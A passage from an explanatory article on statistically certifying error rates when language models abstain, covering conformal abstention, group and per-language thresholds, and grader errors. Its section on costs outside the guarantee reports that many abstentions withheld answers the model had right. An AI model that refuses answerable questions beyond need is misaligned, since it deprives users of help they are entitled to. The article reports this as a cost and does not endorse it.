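| Every remaining claim true, 95 percent | 50 replies with a false claim | 25% |

If at most 5 percent of a system's answers are wrong, then at most 5 percent of all questions get a wrong answer. The reverse is guaranteed only if the system answers every question. If it answers only 20 percent of them, a developer who wants at most 5 percent of answers to be wrong must limit wrong answers to 1 percent of all questions. Guarantees about questions and guarantees about claims share a weakness, which is that a system can meet them by giving empty replies, since these count as successes.

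A system that always abstains breaks none of these promises. For a system that sometimes answers, a promise of no false answers depends on assumptions about the truth and the data, like those behind the agreement rule, because testing can't establish it.

### Certifying an error rate per answer

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to certify an error rate per answer for an existing model. The method needs a confidence score that ranks the model's answers, but the score doesn't have to be calibrated. The developer sets a threshold and runs the model on held-out questions with known answers. If m answers score above the threshold and k of them are wrong, the true error rate is at most b, with confidence 1 − δ, where b solves

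sum over j from 0 to k of C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. At any higher rate, this chance would be less than δ.

If none of 300 answers is wrong, the upper bound b on the error rate at 95 percent confidence is the solution to (1 − b)^300 = 0.05, which is 0.99 percent. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of answers. Certifying an error rate of at most 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 answers without an error, and no number of answers can certify a rate of zero.

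To be certified at a 5 percent error rate, a system must have an error rate below 5 percent on the sample. If 15 of the 300 answers are wrong, which is 5 percent, the upper bound on the error rate is about 7.6 percent. The bound falls below 5 percent only if at most eight answers are wrong.

This calculation assumes that the developer chose the threshold before looking at the answers. If someone tries many thresholds and keeps the best, that threshold may have done well by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search tests about log₂ n thresholds on a sample of n questions and divides δ equally among them. With 1,000 questions, it tests ten thresholds, and the bound for 300 answers without an error rises from 1 percent to about 1.75 percent. The search can end at a threshold whose bound is above the target, so the developer should report the bound.

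They tested the method on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their network would have misclassified about 6 percent of the images if it had classified them all. By letting it abstain, they certified an error rate of 1 percent at 99.9 percent confidence, and the network still classified 79 percent of the test images. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to language models' answers.

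A confidence of 95 percent means that for up to one sample in 20, the method may certify a threshold whose true error rate is too high. Some methods guarantee only that the error rate is low enough on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. Suppose a method picks a threshold with a 2 percent error rate for nine samples in ten, and one with a 32 percent error rate for the tenth. If coverage is the same each time, the average error rate is 5 percent. But the developer deploys only one threshold, chosen from one sample, and its error rate may be 32 percent.

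Even an average can be hard to guarantee per answer. As the threshold falls, the next answer let through may be right or wrong, so the error rate per answer can go down as well as up. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found a counterexample to an earlier method that chose the most permissive threshold that seemed to meet the target on the sample. They also show how low coverage magnifies a small excess. If a method may overshoot its error budget by β per question, then

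error rate per answer ≤ target + β / coverage

With a target of 5 percent and coverage of 20 percent, an overshoot of one percentage point allows 10 percent of answers to be wrong.

### Conformal abstention

An error rate per question is easier to control, because wrong answers can only become fewer as the threshold rises. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use this fact to set a threshold from n held-out questions. If the system answers k of them wrongly, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

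(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted error rate. With 99 questions and a limit of 10 percent, k can be at most nine. If new questions come from the same source, the system answers at most 10 percent of them wrongly, on average over both the new questions and the samples.

One test of this method used Gemini Pro on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with a limit of 10 percent. The confidence score was the model's estimate of how many of ten further answers to the same question matched its first one. After calibration on 800 questions, the system answered 7.1 percent of test questions wrongly and abstained on 65.3 percent. The error rate was within the limit, but about a fifth of the answers the system gave were wrong.

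With a cruder score, the system had to abstain on every question to meet the limit. This score counted how many of the ten other answers matched the first, so it could only be a whole number from 0 to 10. Even when the system answered only if all ten matched, it got too many questions wrong.

The choice of denominator matters less when coverage is high. On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, the system with the first score answered 8.2 percent of questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7 percent, so about 9.3 percent of the answers it gave were wrong.

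All these methods need new questions to resemble the old ones. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops that assumption and limits errors as a share of the answers given. An adversary may choose each question knowing everything the system has done so far, but not its next response. The system picks a confidence threshold at random, favouring those that have worked well, and answers if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise it says "I don't know". If it answers, the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That verdict gives information about many thresholds, because if the answer's confidence was 0.8, every threshold below 0.8 would also have let it through.

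After T questions, the number of wrong answers exceeds the permitted number by at most order √T. Ignoring constant factors, that is at most 100 extra errors in 10,000 questions. If the system answers 2,000 of those questions, the extra errors add up to five percentage points to its error rate among the questions it answers. After a million questions, if it answers the same fraction, they add up to half a point. The guarantee covers the whole run, so early users may get many more wrong answers than later ones. It also depends on users' verdicts, and a user who asks for someone's birthday may not know that "3 July" is wrong.

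### Guarantees for each kind of question

An average over questions can hide a group for which the system always fails. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 units. The ranges are right for 95 percent of patients. If 5 percent of patients are under 25, all of them could get a wrong range while everyone else gets a right one.

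Each patient would prefer a 95 percent guarantee for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that no method can provide this in a useful form without assumptions about the data. When patients differ in continuous measurements such as weight, the sample almost certainly contains nobody identical to the new patient. The sample therefore can't rule out that people with exactly those measurements respond quite differently from everyone else. To keep the guarantee in every such case, a method has to give ranges whose average length is infinite.

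The requirement is easy to satisfy. A doctor could tell a random 95 percent of patients "your blood pressure will change by some amount" and give the others an empty range. Every patient, whatever their age or history, would then have a 95 percent chance of receiving a true statement, but would learn nothing from it. Answering a question about someone's birthday by listing all 365 dates is similarly uninformative. The theorem therefore limits how informative the answers can be, and errors are avoidable if the answers are uninformative enough.

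Barber and colleagues then try a weaker requirement, 95 percent accuracy within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. An average accuracy of 99.5 percent is enough to meet it. Even if all the errors fall in a single group containing a tenth of patients, 0.5 percent of all patients is only 5 percent of that group. But ranges that are right 99.5 percent of the time are usually much wider than ranges that are right 95 percent of the time, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. A developer can likewise keep a chatbot's wrong answers to 5 percent within every group that makes up at least a tenth of questions by limiting them to 0.5 percent overall, but the chatbot will then answer fewer questions.

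The proof relies on the groups being arbitrary. If the developer names a few groups in advance, such as men under 25, calibrating separately within each is enough. Assumptions about the data also help. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes a method that gives approximate guarantees for individual cases by assuming the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

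### Groups and languages under one threshold

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on multiple-choice science questions, with a 10 percent limit on the error rate per answer. When the shares of easy and hard questions shifted, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47 percent of trials.

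The proposed remedy is to certify a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. When the mix of questions stayed the same, this method never exceeded the 10 percent error limit in 500 trials with Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, while a single threshold exceeded it in 11 and 9 percent of trials, respectively. Coverage fell from 85 to 48 percent for Qwen and from 70 to 48 percent for Llama. Only about 2 percent of the remaining answers were wrong, far below the limit, so the method withheld many answers it could have kept.

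Small groups are the main difficulty. Certifying with 95 percent confidence that a group's error rate is at most 10 percent takes at least 29 answers, even if none contains an error. If the 5 percent risk of a false certificate is split evenly across five groups, each group needs at least 44.

Equal error rates don't mean equal service, either. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial systems on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. For each request, the systems gave a probability for every option in a fixed list of things the user might want. An application would act on the top option if its probability was at least 90 percent, and pass the request to a person otherwise.

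OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognised "hey siri what's the time" as a question about the time, whether it was asked in English, Swahili or Javanese. Its confidence was 98 percent in English, 52 percent in Swahili and 30 percent in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic response. Of all requests, it handled 59 percent in English, 36 percent in Swahili and 27 percent in Javanese.

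Lower accuracy in other languages explains only part of this. Among requests that a system got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. Yet no system's error rate per answer exceeded 8.2 percent in any language. A developer could therefore report an error rate below 10 percent for all 51 languages without mentioning that Javanese speakers got less than half the automatic service.

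Yao and colleagues also fitted a separate threshold for each language, aiming for an error rate of 5 percent. English coverage was still 17 to 19 percentage points above the average for the other languages. The thresholds included no margin for chance variation, and about half of them missed the target on new requests. Certified thresholds need more data. With 300 graded requests per language, certification succeeded in 63 and 55 percent of cases on two of the systems, and in 11 percent on gpt-6-luna.

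Translating every request into English first almost closed the gap at the 90 percent threshold, reducing it to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. But at an equal error rate of 5 percent, English still led by 7 to 14 points.

### Costs outside the guarantee

A limit on errors doesn't account for the value of the answers a system withholds. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tests a method in which a model questions itself before answering. One version cut the hallucination rate by about a third and abstained on 12 percent of questions. Without the method, the model got only 31 percent of those questions wrong, so more than two-thirds of the abstentions deprived the user of a right answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on who handles the unanswered questions and how quickly.

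Counting errors gives a misspelt film title the same weight as a wrong drug dose. The technique behind conformal abstention can handle graded penalties, as long as they have an upper limit and never rise when the system becomes more cautious. For instance, a developer could count a wrong dose as 1 and a misspelt title as 0.01.

Most guarantees also stop holding when people start asking different kinds of questions. Terven and colleagues' selector did better than a calibrated filter on TriviaQA, but they do not treat this improvement in selecting answers as evidence of reliable abstention across datasets. Online methods adapt when the questions change, but only after users have seen some of the errors.

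The guarantee applies to errors as the grader identifies them. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked automatic graders by hand on 100 answers from Temporal Sequences. A common word-overlap measure misgraded 45 answers, and a language model misgraded four. From this check, they calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the rate measured using the language model. A 10 percent limit on errors under that grader therefore supports only a 15 percent limit on true errors.

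Whether a grader marks right answers wrong or wrong answers right matters as much as how many mistakes it makes. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims in descriptions of images, reversed 15 percent of the calibration grades at random. The system's true error rate stayed below the target, but abstention rose from 25 to 77 percent. When most answers that pass a threshold are right, random reversals cause more right answers to be graded wrong than wrong answers to be graded right, so the method becomes stricter. In *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrates language models that judge which of two replies is better, reversing 20 percent of the grades often reduced coverage almost to zero.

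A lenient grader has the opposite effect. If it passes one wrong answer in five and never fails a right one, a measured error rate of 5 percent means a true rate of 6.25 percent. More calibration data won't reveal the difference if the same grader marks it.

### What a checkable claim has to state

Somebody outside the company should be able to repeat the test and find the claim false. For that, the developer has to state:

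- which outputs count as errors, including hedged, partial and empty replies, and who or what grades them
- whether the rate is out of questions or answers, along with the coverage
- where and when the questions came from, and which groups the developer tested separately
- how many answers the developer graded, how many were wrong, and how many thresholds the developer tried
- the level of confidence, and whether it applies to the deployed threshold or to an average over samples

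A pharmacy's chatbot might come with this statement: "We drew 1,500 questions at random from those our customers asked in English in November 2026. The system answered 300 of them, using a threshold we set beforehand. Two pharmacists found eight of those answers false, counting hedged claims as answers. With 95 percent confidence, at most 5 percent of the system's answers to such questions are false."

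A sceptic could then draw new questions from the same source, keep the same threshold and have pharmacists grade another 300 answers. If the true error rate were 5 percent or lower, the chance of finding 25 or more false answers would be below 1 percent.
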